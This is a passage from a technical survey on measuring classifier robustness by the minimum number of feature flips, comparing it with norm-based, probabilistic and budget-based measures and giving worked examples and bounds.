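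Under a one-hot encoding, changing a category flips two bits, while changing a yes-or-no feature stored as a single bit flips one. *Minimum Specification Perturbation* (Dang, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) applies a count of the same form to the choices an analyst makes in a statistical study, and proves that giving each choice its own fixed block of bits can raise the count but never lower it. Many engineers drop one category from a one-hot encoding and represent it by all zeros. Changing to or from that category then flips one bit, while changing between any two others flips two, so the count depends on which category the engineer dropped.

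The inequality holds only if the search stays among valid codes. Turning off the bit for blood type A without turning on another takes one flip but describes a patient with no blood type. If the search allows such strings, the count can fall below the true number of changed features. *CaFA* (2025), an attack on neural networks for tabular data, therefore requires exactly one bit in each block to be 1. *TabAttackBench* (2025), which compares attacks on such data, reports that one-hot encoding significantly affects how many features the attacks appear to change. *Adequate and fair explanations* (2020) assumes Boolean features because n of them can define one feature with n values. This encoding preserves what a classifier can express, but not the count of changed features.

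Weighting each bit change by its cost can correct the distortion. Kireev and colleagues (2023) assign zero cost to the bit that switches off and the full cost of the change to the bit that switches on. With all costs set to 1, a change of category counts as 1 rather than 2.

Duplicate features are harder to correct for. Copying each input of the three-input neuron and halving the weights gives each copy of A a weight of 0.575, each copy of B 0.475 and each copy of C −0.525. When the copies agree, the new neuron gives the same outputs as the old one. The input 110 becomes 111100, and its total is still 2.10. If the copies can change separately, flipping both copies of A lowers the total to 0.95, which is still above the threshold of 0.52. Flipping one copy of C as well lowers it to 0.425, which changes the output. The minimum number of flips needed to change the output has risen from 2 to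 3, although the copies add no information.

If the copies always change together, a shortest change alters two original inputs and therefore four features. Counting each pair of copies as one feature brings the count back to 2. Whether 3 is right depends on what the copies are. Three thermometers in a furnace are harder to tamper with than one, but three columns that a program fills from the same reading are not.

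Dividing by the number of features doesn't help. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (2026) reports the smallest number of changed features both as a raw count and divided by the number of features, to make datasets of different widths easier to compare. For the neuron, when the copies can change separately, the raw count rises from 2 to 3 but the divided count falls from 2/3 to 3/6. The duplicated neuron is therefore more robust on this input by the raw count and less robust by the divided count.

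The values that a feature may take can matter as much as the number of features. Dang and colleagues reanalysed a dataset on a job-training programme and counted how many of four analytical decisions had to change before the estimated effect on earnings significantly changed sign. With two options per decision, three decisions had to change. When they added more options, changing one decision was enough, because the new options included a richer set of control variables. Adding options can lower such a count but never raise it, so 1 is the only nonzero count that is certain to stay the same as options are added.

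### Changes that come together and changes that cannot happen

Counting features also assumes that a person or an attacker can change one feature and leave the rest alone. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that decides on credit from income and length of employment. A new job raises the applicant's income but resets the length of employment, so the application may still fail. Waiting for a raise increases both, so the raise needed may be smaller than an explanation based on income alone would suggest. Both actions change two features, and there may be no action that produces the change with the smallest Hamming distance, a higher income with everything else fixed.

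A better model of such cases lists the available actions, rates how hard each one is, and works out how it would change the features. *A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers* does part of this by separating features that a person can change directly from features that change only as a consequence. It estimates the second group from the first, so its results depend on the accuracy of that estimate. Correlation in the training data isn't enough to build such a model, because changing one feature doesn't necessarily change the features correlated with it. Umbrella sales, for example, are correlated with rainfall but don't cause it.

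Some combinations of feature values are impossible. An infinite weight can rule out a change to one feature, but it can't express a rule about two, such as "nobody owns a home outright and also has a mortgage on it", so the search has to exclude those inputs explicitly. One method is to give every forbidden input the same label as x and then compute the count as usual, since the search looks only for inputs with a different label. With a satisfiability solver, adding the rules to the formula is enough.

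Suppose that in the neuron's domain C can be 1 only if B is 1. This excludes 001 and 101. Flipping B and C from 110 would give 101, so only the pairs AB and AC remain. The ordinary count stays at 2, but with the earlier costs the cost-weighted count rises from 2 to 6. Izza and Marques-Silva wrote in 2023 that they knew of no robustness work that accounted for disallowed inputs, although researchers on formal explanations had already begun to use rules like this one. Ignoring the rules can only make the count too low, so any guarantee based on it still holds, but an attack found this way may rely on an input that could not occur in practice.

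### What equal weights make easier to compute

The greedy rule for linear classifiers is correct under Hamming distance because all flips cost the same. With unequal costs, it flips A and then C on 110, which costs 6 when the minimum is 2. Ranking features by score per unit of cost finds the lowest-cost change here, flipping B and C, but it can also fail. It does so on the input 111 for a neuron that outputs 1 when 7P + 5Q + 5R ≥ 8, with flip costs of 6, 5 and 5. P has the best ratio, so this rule flips P, which leaves a sum of 10, and then Q, for a total cost of 11. Flipping Q and R instead leaves a sum of 7 and costs 10.

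With unequal costs, the task is to choose features whose scores add up to at least a required amount at the lowest total cost. This is a form of the knapsack problem and is NP-hard, which can be shown by reduction from the subset sum problem: given a list of positive whole numbers, do some of them add up to a target T? Suppose each number has a feature whose score and cost both equal that number, and the output changes once the total score falls by at least T. Then a change that costs at most T exists exactly when some of the numbers add up to T. Subset sum is also the reason the problem is hard for ensembles of two linear classifiers.

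The problem remains manageable when the numbers are small and whole. Working through the features one at a time, we can build a table of the lowest cost of achieving each possible reduction in the total. *FastFlip* (2024) uses this standard method on a problem of the same form, choosing which instructions in a program to protect from errors. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* uses an integer-programming solver instead. After finding a lowest-cost change, it excludes that combination of features and solves the problem again, giving the user a list of alternatives.

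Decision diagrams cope with costs more easily. At a node that tests feature i, the recurrence becomes

r_c = min(r_c on the branch x takes, c_i + r_c on the other branch)

For 110 with costs of 5, 1 and 1, the node for A gives min(2, 5 + 1) = 2. The work still grows in proportion to the size of the diagram. This is consistent with the hardness of the linear case, because a neuron with large weights may need an enormous diagram. When the weights are small whole numbers and the nodes correspond to running totals, the recurrence performs much the same computation as filling in the knapsack table.

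In the min-and-sum rule that Ji and Darwiche use for random forests, a feature's weight can also replace 1. This works when the weight depends only on which feature changes. If it also depends on the new value, the complete reason doesn't contain enough information.

Equal weights also make certificates easier to interpret. If a certificate rules out a changed prediction for every edit to k or fewer features, then changing the prediction takes edits to at least k + 1 features. With unequal weights, ruling out every edit with a total weight of k or less shows only that the minimum total weight is greater than k. The next possible value depends on which sums the weights can form.

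Equal weights don't make every counting problem easy. *FAME* (2026) weights all features equally and explains a neural network's decision by leaving as many of them as possible out of the explanation, subject to one linear constraint for each rival class. With two classes there is only one constraint and the problem is simple, but with three or more it is NP-hard, and *FAME* uses a greedy approximation.

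### Distances for mixed data

Many tables contain both categories and numbers, and Hamming distance ignores how much the numbers change. A common compromise is the Heterogeneous Euclidean-Overlap Metric, or HEOM. For a categorical feature, the difference is 0 if the values agree and 1 if they don't. For a numeric feature, it is |a − b| divided by a scale such as the feature's range. HEOM is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If all features are categorical, this equals the square root of the Hamming distance, so both metrics rank changes in the same order.

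*ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) builds a robustness score from the heterogeneous Euclidean-overlap metric (HEOM). For each record in a validation set, the system looks for the nearest record with a different prediction, then averages the HEOM distances within each class. The search starts from a real training record and mixes its values with those of the validation record, so the distance it finds is an upper bound on the smallest distance that changes the prediction. The system also gives a higher explainability score when fewer features have to change. A model whose decisions flip after one feature changes therefore tends to score high on explainability and low on robustness.

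HEOM replaces equal weights by dividing each numeric difference by the feature's range, while any change of category counts as 1. If incomes in a dataset run from $20,000 to $120,000, a $5,000 raise counts as 0.05, so a change of job category counts 20 times as much. Adding one applicant who earns $1,020,000 makes the category change count 200 times as much as the same raise for every applicant. De and colleagues also allow scaling by the standard deviation or the mean absolute deviation, which gives different relative weights. The Gower distance, which the software package *counterfactuals* (2023) uses, also divides numeric differences by the range.

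Distances of this type can favour small changes to many features. Moving 16 numeric features by 5% of their range gives a HEOM distance of 0.2, a fifth of the distance for one changed category, whereas counting changed features gives 16 against 1. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* reports an extreme case, in which minimising cost without limiting the number of changed features altered between 99.4% and 100% of features on every dataset.

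*GeCo* (2021), a system for finding such changes quickly, lets the user combine L0, L1 and L∞ distances with adjustable weights. Putting all the weight on L0 gives the ordinary count of changed features. *CaFA* instead limits the largest scaled change to any feature and, within that limit, tries to alter as few features as possible. It treats the size of the largest change as the extent of an attacker's effort and the number of changed features as the variety of that effort. Keeping these two measures separate seems preferable to combining them into one score when nobody can justify a particular weighting.

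### The case for equal weights

The best argument for weighting features equally is that reliable weights are often unavailable. Biggio and colleagues gave this reason for counting features in attacks, and Dang and colleagues make a similar point about analytical decisions: "Unit cost is a declaration, not a claim that all decisions matter equally". They want any weights to come from outside the data, so that nobody can tune them to get a convenient answer. Readers who disagree with equal weights can apply their own to the published list of results. This works because Dang and colleagues evaluate every combination. A list of only the shortest changes isn't enough, since three changes with low weights may total less than two with high weights.

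Equal weights also put models on the same scale, provided that the models use the same features in the same encoding, but the resulting ranking can change when the weights do. A classifier that just outputs A changes its output whenever A flips, so its model robustness is 1, against 1.25 for the three-input neuron. If A has a weight above 1 while B and C keep a weight of 1, the neuron's average stays at 1.25, because for every input, at least one of the lowest-weight changes that alter the output avoids A. The other classifier's average equals the weight of A, so the ranking reverses once that weight exceeds 1.25. At a weight of 5, that classifier scores 5 and the neuron still scores 1.25.

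The remaining advantage of Hamming distance, that "two features must change" is easy to understand, largely holds for pixels or words in a fixed vocabulary. In a credit record, changing two features may take one action or several, or may be impossible, so the reader needs to see which features are involved.

A defender who knows only part of the costs can still get a useful guarantee from the count. Any successful change alters at least r(x) features, so it costs at least as much as the r(x) cheapest features together. *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (2018) similarly pairs a number of features with a minimum total cost when it defines robustness for a pool of decision trees. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso note that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a system that is robust at those costs is also robust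 at higher ones. On 110, the two cheapest features cost 1 each, which gives a bound of 2, which equals the true cost. For the classifier that outputs A, the bound is 1 but the true cost is 5.

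## How the count relates to other robustness measures

Most research on adversarial examples measures how far an input moves, not how many of its features change. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019) gives the usual definition of a decision's robustness as the size of the smallest change to x that alters the prediction. Any norm, a standard way of giving a length to a list of numbers, can measure that size. The minimum flip count has the same definition, except that size is the number of changed features. This number isn't a norm, because doubling a change doubles its length but leaves the number of changed features the same. Most disagreements between the count and the other measures come from this difference.

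### Features that are 0 or 1

Let δ_i be the change to feature i. The L1 distance is the sum of the |δ_i|, the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the δ_i², and the L∞ distance is the largest |δ_i|. If every feature is 0 or 1 both before and after the change, each feature that changes moves by 1. Changing k features therefore gives an L1 distance of k, an L2 distance of √k and an L∞ distance of 1.

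Since √k grows with k, L1 and L2 give the same nearest inputs as the count and rank decisions in the same order. L∞ does not distinguish between the decisions. On the three-input neuron, it is 1 for all eight inputs. In general, an L∞ budget below 1 allows no change, while a budget of 1 allows every input to change at once.

The average count and the average L2 distance can rank two sets of decisions differently. Four decisions with counts of 1, 1, 5 and 5 have a higher average count than four with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 3 (3 against 2.75), but a lower average L2 distance (1.62 against 1.65).

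The agreement also ends if the altered input may contain fractions, such as grey pixels given to a network that normally receives black and white ones. The neuron's inputs 100 and 101 both have a count of 1. With fractions allowed, their smallest L∞ changes are about 0.29 and 0.21, so 100 is more robust than 101 under L∞.

### Continuous features

A linear classifier is again the easiest place to see what happens. Suppose its total is m above the threshold, and suppose that reaching the threshold is enough to change the output. An attacker has to lower the total by m, and each distance limits how much a change can lower it:

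- If no feature moves by more than ε, the total falls by at most ε times the sum of the |w_i|, where w_i is the weight of feature i. The smallest L∞ distance is therefore m / Σ|w_i|.
- One unit of movement lowers the total by at most the largest |w_i|, so the smallest L1 distance is m / max|w_i|.
- By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of L2 length ε lowers the total by at most ε√(Σw_i²), and it achieves this when each feature moves in proportion to its weight. The smallest L2 distance is m / √(Σw_i²).

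*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives these three formulas. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) derives all three from Hölder's inequality, of which Cauchy–Schwarz is a special case. The formulas do not account for limits on feature values, so they are exact only when at least one smallest change stays within those limits.

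The count depends on the limits on feature values. Without limits, changing any single feature with a nonzero weight could flip the prediction, so every non-constant linear classifier would have r(x) = 1. With limits, let u_i be the furthest that feature i can move in the direction that lowers the total. Changing feature i lowers the total by at most |w_i|u_i, and the greedy rule for binary features gives r(x) with these amounts as the scores.

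Suppose two linear classifiers, P and Q, both have a margin m of 4 on an input with 100 features, each of which can range from 0 to 1 and is currently 0.5. P has a weight of 10 on one feature and 0 on the other 99, while Q has a weight of 1 on every feature.

| Smallest change that alters the output | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4/10 = 0.4 | 4/1 = 4 |
| L2 | 4/√(10²) = 0.4 | 4/√(100 × 1²) = 0.4 |
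| L∞ | 4/10 = 0.4 | 4/100 = 0.04 |
| Count | 1 | 8 |

For P, lowering the one feature that matters from 0.5 to 0.1 is enough to change the classification. Q has a margin of 4, and lowering a feature from 0.5 to 0 takes only 0.5 off the total, so eight features have to go to 0. The L2 distance is the same for both classifiers, but P is ten times as robust as Q by L∞, and Q is eight times as robust as P by the count. If Q's margin were 3, P would also be more robust by L2 (0.4 to 0.3), and Q would still be more robust by the count (6 to 1).

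L1 distance ranks the classifiers in the same order as the count here, but not always. Suppose two of the features were at 0.9, and a third classifier gave each of them a weight of 20 and needed its total to rise by 4. Each feature can rise by only 0.1, which adds 2 to the total, so both must change. This classifier has a count of 2 and an L1 distance of 0.2, whereas P has a lower count and a higher L1 distance.

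The measures can also rank two inputs to the same classifier differently. Göpfert and colleagues prove that for a single linear classifier, switching between L1, L2 and L∞ multiplies every distance by the same constant, so the ranking of inputs stays the same. Switching to the count can change the ranking. Consider a classifier on binary features that outputs 1 when 5A + B + C + D + E ≥ 2. The input 11000 has a total of 6, so its margin is larger than that of 01111, which has a total of 4. But flipping A alone changes the output for 11000, while changing it for 01111 takes three flips.

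When the boundary is curved, points at the same L2 distance from it can be at different L1 and L∞ distances. Göpfert and colleagues place points around a parabola so that each is at L2 distance 1 from the boundary, but their L1 and L∞ distances vary.

### What one distance implies about another

For any change that alters k features,

L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √k × L2 ≤ k × L∞

Göpfert and colleagues state these inequalities with the total number of features in place of k. Unchanged features add nothing to any of the distances, so the inequalities also hold with k.

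If k features change and none can move by more than 1, the chain gives L1 ≤ k and L2² ≤ k. A shortest flip changes r(x) features, so its L1 distance is at most r(x). The smallest L1 distance that changes the output is therefore a lower bound on the count, and so is the square of the smallest L2 distance. These bounds can be loose, as for Q, where they are 4 and 0.16 but the count is 8. A feature at 0.5 can move by at most 0.5, so the L1 bound can be doubled to 8, which is exact.

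L∞ gives no useful bound of this kind. Göpfert and colleagues point out that a classifier that withstands every L∞ change of size ε also withstands every L1 and L2 change of size ε, because those changes never move any feature by more than ε. But a change to a single feature can be as large as that feature's whole range, and a guarantee for small ε doesn't cover changes that large. Experiments are needed to determine whether networks trained against L∞ or L2 changes also resist changes to a few pixels.

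A count of 1 means that some change of at most 1 in L1, L2 and L∞ distance alters the output. A small change can also alter the output when the count is high. Q's count is 8, yet moving every feature by 0.04 alters the output.

### The nearest flip and the chance of a flip

The distances discussed so far all depend on the nearest input with a different label. Random noise can land anywhere around x, so its effect also depends on how many of the inputs around x have a different label.

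Suppose that each of 100 binary features flips by mistake with probability 0.01, independently of the others. A classifier that simply outputs its first feature has a count of 1, and its output changes with probability 0.01. Another classifier outputs 1 when at least 99 of the features are 1. On the input where all 100 are 1, a single flip changes nothing, but flipping any two features changes the output, so r(x) = 2. The probability of two or more flips is

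1 − 0.99^100 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.99^99 ≈ 1 − 0.366 − 0.370 = 0.264

The decision with the higher count is about 26 times as likely to change.

To see why, let N_k be the number of sets of exactly k features whose joint flip changes the output. If every feature flips with probability p, the output changes with probability

the sum over k of N_k × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k)

The count is the smallest k for which N_k is nonzero, so it identifies the first nonzero term in the sum but not the size of any term. In the example, only one of the possible single flips changes the first classifier's output, while 4,950 pairs of flips change the second's. When errors are rare enough, the first nonzero term dominates and the count ranks the classifiers correctly. At p = 0.0001, the probability of a changed output is 0.0001 for the first classifier and about 0.00005 for the second. The two probabilities are equal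 near p = 0.0002, where the order reverses.

The count sets an upper bound on the risk that errors change the output. Fewer than r(x) errors can never change it, so the chance of a change is at most the chance of r(x) or more errors. With 100 features and p = 0.01, a count of 5 means the chance of a change is below 0.35%.

In *Don't Fear the Bit Flips*, Sala, Kabir and colleagues study naive Bayes classifiers whose binary features pass through faulty storage or circuits, where each feature can have its own error rate. They call the chance that the output stays the same the same-classification probability. The greedy rule finds the count for such a classifier almost immediately, but computing this probability exactly requires summing over all 2^n error patterns, a problem related to subset sum. Their approximation sorts the features' effects on the total into a fixed number of buckets and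 then multiplies polynomials, which takes on the order of n² log n operations.

The aim is to decide which features should get error-correcting bits. In one example with two features and an error rate of 0.1, the more informative feature alone determines the output. The same-classification probability is 0.900 without protection, 0.963 if the features share four extra bits equally, and 0.991 if the determining feature gets all four. In another example, one feature is again slightly more informative, but the output depends on both. The probability is then 0.964 if the features share the bits equally and 0.946 if either feature gets them all.

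### When features are missing

The same-decision probability has a similar name but concerns features not yet observed. It is the chance that a decision based on the features known so far would stay the same once all the others were known. Chen, Choi and Darwiche use it in *Algorithms and Applications for the Same-Decision Probability* to decide when to stop gathering information and what to gather next. A doctor might skip further tests if the results would almost certainly not change the diagnosis.

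*Optimal Feature Selection for Decision Robustness in Bayesian Networks* (2017) illustrates the expected same-decision probability, which is the probability that a decision made after reading one feature matches the decision made with all of them, averaged over the possible values of the feature read. In its example, a conference wants to accept a paper only if the paper is good with at least 60% probability. Given two reviews and an area chair's summary of them, the right policy is to accept exactly when both reviews are positive. If the programme chair has time to read only one of the three, the second review is the most informative about quality, but following it matches the full-information decision on only 90% of papers, compared with 92% for following the area chair's summary.

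In the same example, the same-decision probability and the minimum flip count can differ. Once the first review is known to be negative, rejection is certain to stand, so the same-decision probability is 1. But if the second review is positive, the minimum flip count is only 1, because reversing the first review would get the paper accepted. The count allows known values to change, while the same-decision probability only fills in unknown ones. The same-decision probability also requires a probability model of how the features depend on each other. Computing it is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, and harder still for general Bayesian networks.

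### Why the nearest counterfactual is not enough

In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) argue against using distance to the nearest counterfactual, the closest input with a different label, as a general robustness score. They consider an insurer that rejects a customer and wants to show that slightly different data would have led to the same decision. They argue that the insurer needs the probability that realistic errors would change the output.

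Noise can be more likely to change the output for one input than for another at the same distance from the decision boundary, because the boundary's shape also matters. For example, suppose a rule outputs 1 only when two measurements both exceed their thresholds. One input exceeds both thresholds by 1 unit, and another exceeds one by 1 unit and the other by a wide margin. Both are 1 unit from the nearest input with a different output. If each measurement has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, the output changes with probability 29% for the first input, which is near the corner of the boundary, and 16% for the second.

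Noise can vary in size between directions and between inputs, as with a temperature sensor that is less accurate in hot weather. A distance that takes the noise into account would help with this variation, but not with the shape of the decision boundary.

Scher and Trügler make an exception for linear classifiers, whose decision boundaries are flat. The exception is correct for Euclidean distance and noise that is equally strong in all directions. P and Q have equal L2 distances, so normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 on each feature changes their outputs with the same probability, about 2.3%. The exception doesn't hold for the count, which is 1 for P and 8 for Q despite this equal probability. The example with 100 binary features is another counterexample, since both of its classifiers are linear.

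Scher and Trügler drew 10,000 noisy copies of each test input and compared the share of copies that kept the input's label with the distance to an adversarial example. On a small dataset of iris flowers and another of radar signals, the two measures ranked some of the inputs differently. They also tested a network that predicts fog at Graz airport from ten weather variables, using published uncertainty estimates for each hour's data. Most predictions hardly ever changed, and none changed more than half the time. The airport could not have learned this from the distances alone. These experiments measured how far inputs moved rather than how many features changed, but the argument about the boundary applies to both measures.

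The precision of a share estimated by sampling depends on the number of samples, not the number of features, although Scher and Trügler expect sampling to fail when there are many features. Rare changes are a more serious problem, since detecting a one-in-a-million change takes millions of samples. Sampling also requires a known noise distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses this by learning a deliberately pessimistic one.

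### Noise and adversaries

An adversary chooses which features to change. Against the classifier that outputs its first feature, an adversary who knows the rule will flip that feature and succeed every time, even though random errors change the output in only one case in a hundred. The attacker's success depends on the size of the smallest harmful change and hardly at all on how many such changes exist. A worst-case measure also needs no assumption about how the data are distributed, which is one reason Marro and Lombardi use one.

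Whether the count is a suitable measure depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who can flip two features but doesn't know which ones matter has a 2% chance of changing the first-feature classifier's output. The same attack always works on the input with 100 ones, even though the count is higher there. The count suits an attacker who can study the model or send it enough queries to find the weak features.

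Image classifiers withstand random noise much better than they withstand attacks. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 229 trained models by their probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under random changes of limited size. The table gives its results for one network design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The noise columns cover only images that the model classifies correctly without noise.

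| Training | Correct under attack | Correct under noise up to 0.03 | Correct under noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| On images with random noise | 0.05% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| On images altered by an attack | 49.46% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The noise and the attacks could alter every pixel slightly, so these figures don't measure robustness by the number of pixels changed. They do show that a model can withstand nearly all small random changes but no deliberate ones. Training against attacks helped with both but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 94.85% to 83.83%. Training on noise barely helped against attacks.

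*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes training models to withstand most changes to an input instead of all of them. This is reasonable against faulty sensors, but it offers little protection against an attacker who can find the remaining changes.

### Minimum distance and a fixed budget

Many papers report robust accuracy at a fixed budget instead of a distance or a probability. With a budget of k feature changes, robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that the attack cannot make it misclassify by changing up to k features. If the attack always finds a successful change when one exists, these are the correctly classified inputs with r(x) > k. A weaker attack makes the figure too high.

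A single budget shows only whether each decision withstands changes within that budget, so the ranking of two models can change with the budget. Suppose models F and G classify every test input correctly. All of F's decisions have a count of 3, while half of G's have a count of 2 and half have a count of 6.

| Budget k | Robust accuracy of F | Robust accuracy of G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
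| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 to 5 | 0% | 50% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

F has higher robust accuracy at a budget of 2, and G has higher robust accuracy at budgets of 3 to 5. The average count is 3 for F and 4 for G. For models that make no mistakes, the average count equals the sum of the robust accuracies over all budgets from 0 upwards, so it is higher for G but doesn't show that half of G's decisions are easier to change than any of F's.

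Risse and colleagues found that which of two trained networks is more robust can depend on the budget, using L∞ budgets on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 1/255, a network trained on attacked images had an error rate of 38%, compared with 43% for one trained with a loss function designed for robustness. At 4/255 the order reversed, with 68% against 57%, and at 8/255 the gap widened to 92% against 73%. They also proved that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the other is more robust at every budget on the second. Of the 22 conference papers on robustness they checked, 12 gave results for only one budget.

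They recommend plotting the error rate against every budget, a plot they call a robustness curve. The curve can also show when training has fitted a model to one particular test. Two of their networks had curves that bent close to the budget used in training, which may mean that training had moved the decision boundary only just beyond that distance from the inputs. When the budget is a count of changed features, training against changes to two features could similarly leave most decisions with r(x) = 3.

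Misclassified inputs need separate treatment because robust accuracy counts them as broken at every budget, including 0, whereas r(x) is at least 1 even when the prediction is wrong. A model with 95% accuracy and a count of 2 on every input therefore has higher robust accuracy than one with 80% accuracy and a count of 5 when the budget is 1, but lower when the budget is 2. Zhang and colleagues leave misclassified inputs out of their noise scores, since resisting changes to a wrong answer is not desirable. Wu and Yu give these inputs a negative distance when finding the smallest margin in a dataset.

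A curve doesn't show which budgets matter. Risse and colleagues suggest comparing budgets with the distance between real examples of different classes. In a sample of 10,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the closest two images of different digits are 19.16 apart in L1 distance. Each pixel can contribute at most 1 to that distance, so any two images of different digits in this sample differ in at least 20 pixels. Changing pixels within a budget of 19 or fewer therefore cannot turn any of these images into another that shows a different digit.

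## Exact counts for small networks, random forests and boosted trees

Researchers have computed exact minimum flip counts for several kinds of trained classifier, most of them small. The average count depends heavily on which inputs are included. For one digit recogniser, changing the output takes nearly 12 pixel flips on average over all possible images, but fewer than five over scanned digits. For random forests trained on tabular data, changing a single feature is usually enough to change the output.

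### Two networks with similar accuracy

Shi and colleagues trained two networks to tell the digit 1 from the digit 2. The images came from USPS, a standard set of handwritten digits, and had 16 by 16 pixels, each black or white. The networks had the same design and differed only in the random seed used for training. In this design, each first-layer neuron depends on a 3 by 3 patch of pixels, each second-layer neuron depends on a 2 by 2 patch of first-layer outputs, and one last neuron produces the label. Every neuron outputs 0 or 1, so each network is a Boolean classifier with 256 features. Shi and colleagues compiled both into circuits and computed these figures exactly:

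| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on test images | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average count over all 2^256 images (model robustness) | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Largest count of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average count over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |
| Nodes in the compiled circuit | 1,298 | 203 |

The accuracies differ by 1.25 percentage points, so an ordinary test would hardly separate the networks, but their model robustness differs by a factor of more than three. Shi and colleagues conclude that when two networks are about equally accurate, the more robust one is preferable. Network 1 is ahead on both averages, but its lead shrinks from a factor of 3.3 over all images to 1.7 over test images, and the smaller lead is more relevant for reading handwriting.

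An average also hides the weakest decisions. For each digit, Shi and colleagues show a test image that Network 2 classifies differently when one well-chosen pixel is flipped. They suggest looking at such images to find anomalies in the data or weaknesses in the classifier, and at the images with the highest counts to see what the network treats as typical of each digit.

They also trained a network of the same design to tell 0 from 1, with an accuracy of 98.74%. For one image of a 0, they found a sufficient reason for the label consisting of only three white pixels. Making those three pixels white makes the network label any image 0, so no image labelled 1 can have a count above 3. Shi and colleagues kept the three pixels white and filled in the rest to look like a 1, and the network still output "0".

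### Why nearly constant classifiers score well

Model robustness counts every possible input equally, which favours classifiers that almost always give the same output. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 for one of the 2^256 images and 0 for all the others. Changing a 0 to a 1 requires turning the image into that one exception. A random image differs from the exception in half its pixels on average, so the classifier's model robustness is about 128, more than ten times that of Network 1.

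Training can produce a classifier like this. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) ran an experiment with random 100-bit strings in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. The correct label was 1 when every bit in a chosen set was 1, and an algorithm called Find-S was used to learn the set. Find-S starts with the rule that all 100 bits must be 1. For each training example with label 1, it drops from the rule every bit that is 0 in that example.

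When the chosen set had 20 or more bits, at most one random string in a million had label 1, and the 7,232 training examples almost never included such a string. Find-S therefore kept its starting rule, which outputs 1 on a single string. The rule was almost always right on random strings because almost all of them had label 0. The rarity of label 1 also led to the rule's high average count of about 50, half the number of bits.

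### The highest average an even split allows

A classifier that gives each label to half of all inputs can't reach such scores. The limit follows from a theorem that Lawrence Harper proved in 1966 about how sets of bit strings grow. Take a set of strings and add every string within t flips of one of its members. A Hamming ball, which contains all strings within some distance of a fixed centre, grows more slowly than any other set of the same size. (If the size falls between those of two balls, the slowest-growing set is the smaller ball plus part of the next layer.)

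Let A be the set of inputs with output 0, and suppose it contains half of all inputs. An input with output 1 has r(x) > t exactly when it is outside A after A has grown by t flips. By Harper's theorem, the share of inputs left outside is largest for every t when A is a Hamming ball. An input with r(x) = k is counted in exactly k of these shares, so adding them up for t = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the contribution of output 1 to the average. A ball therefore gives the largest contribution. Swapping the labels gives the same limit for inputs with output 0.

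If the centre is the all-black image, a ball that covers half of all images contains those with the fewest white pixels. The corresponding classifier is a majority vote. Suppose it outputs 1 when at least 128 of the 256 pixels are white. An image with w white pixels then has a count of 128 − w if w is below 128, and w − 127 otherwise. In a random image, w differs from 128 by 6.38 on average. The 52% of images with output 1 need one flip more than this difference, which adds 0.52 and brings the average count to 6.90.

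This vote gives output 1 slightly more than half the time because of the ties at 128, but Harper's bound for an exactly even split is also 6.90. A majority vote that ignores one pixel splits the images exactly evenly and scores 6.88, so the bound is nearly attainable. For n features the limit is close to √(n/2π) + 1/2, so quadrupling the number of pixels roughly doubles it.

Network 1 scores 11.77, so it must label random images unevenly. Its design makes the limit tighter still. The patches advance two positions at a time and never extend past the edge of the image, which leaves some pixels on the right and at the bottom unused. The output can depend on at most a 13 by 13 block, or 169 pixels. The other pixels have no effect on the count, so the limit for 169 features applies. The same argument works for uneven splits and gives these maximum averages:

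| Share of inputs with the rarer label | 169 pixels | 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 11.5 |
| 1% | 15.7 | 19.2 |
| A single input | 84.5 | 128 |

With 169 pixels, an average of 11.77 is possible only if Network 1 gives the rarer label to at most about 4.5% of random images. Harper's theorem also limits the average count for images with that label to about three. Nearly all of the 11.77 therefore comes from random images with the more common label. The test set contains plenty of both digits, which may partly explain why its average is so much lower.

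Network 2's value of 3.62 is below the limit for an even split, so it doesn't show whether that network favours one label. The threefold gap between the two networks could reflect differences in how sensitive they are to pixel changes, how often they output each label, or both. Reports of model robustness should therefore also give each label's share of the inputs, which is easy to compute once the circuit exists.

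### How many flips lead to an error

Harper's theorem also limits how far inputs can be from a mistake. Diochnos and colleagues apply a version of it to the error region, the set of inputs on which a classifier h disagrees with the correct label c. They define the risk under r flips as the probability that a random input x lies within r flips of this region:

Risk_r = the probability that some x' with d(x, x') ≤ r has h(x') ≠ c(x')

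With r = 0, this is the ordinary error rate. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits and the error rate is 1%. The following numbers of flips are then enough, whatever the task and the classifier:

| Goal | When n is large | For every n | For n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the risk from 1% to 50% | 1.17√n | 1.52√n | 24.3 |
| Raise the risk from 1% to 99% | 2.34√n | 3.04√n | 48.6 |
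| Reach an error from every input (average number of flips) | 1.17√n | 1.53√n | 24.4 |

The last column uses the bounds that hold for every n. More generally, raising the risk from μ, which is at most 1/2, to μ', which is at least 1/2, takes no more than

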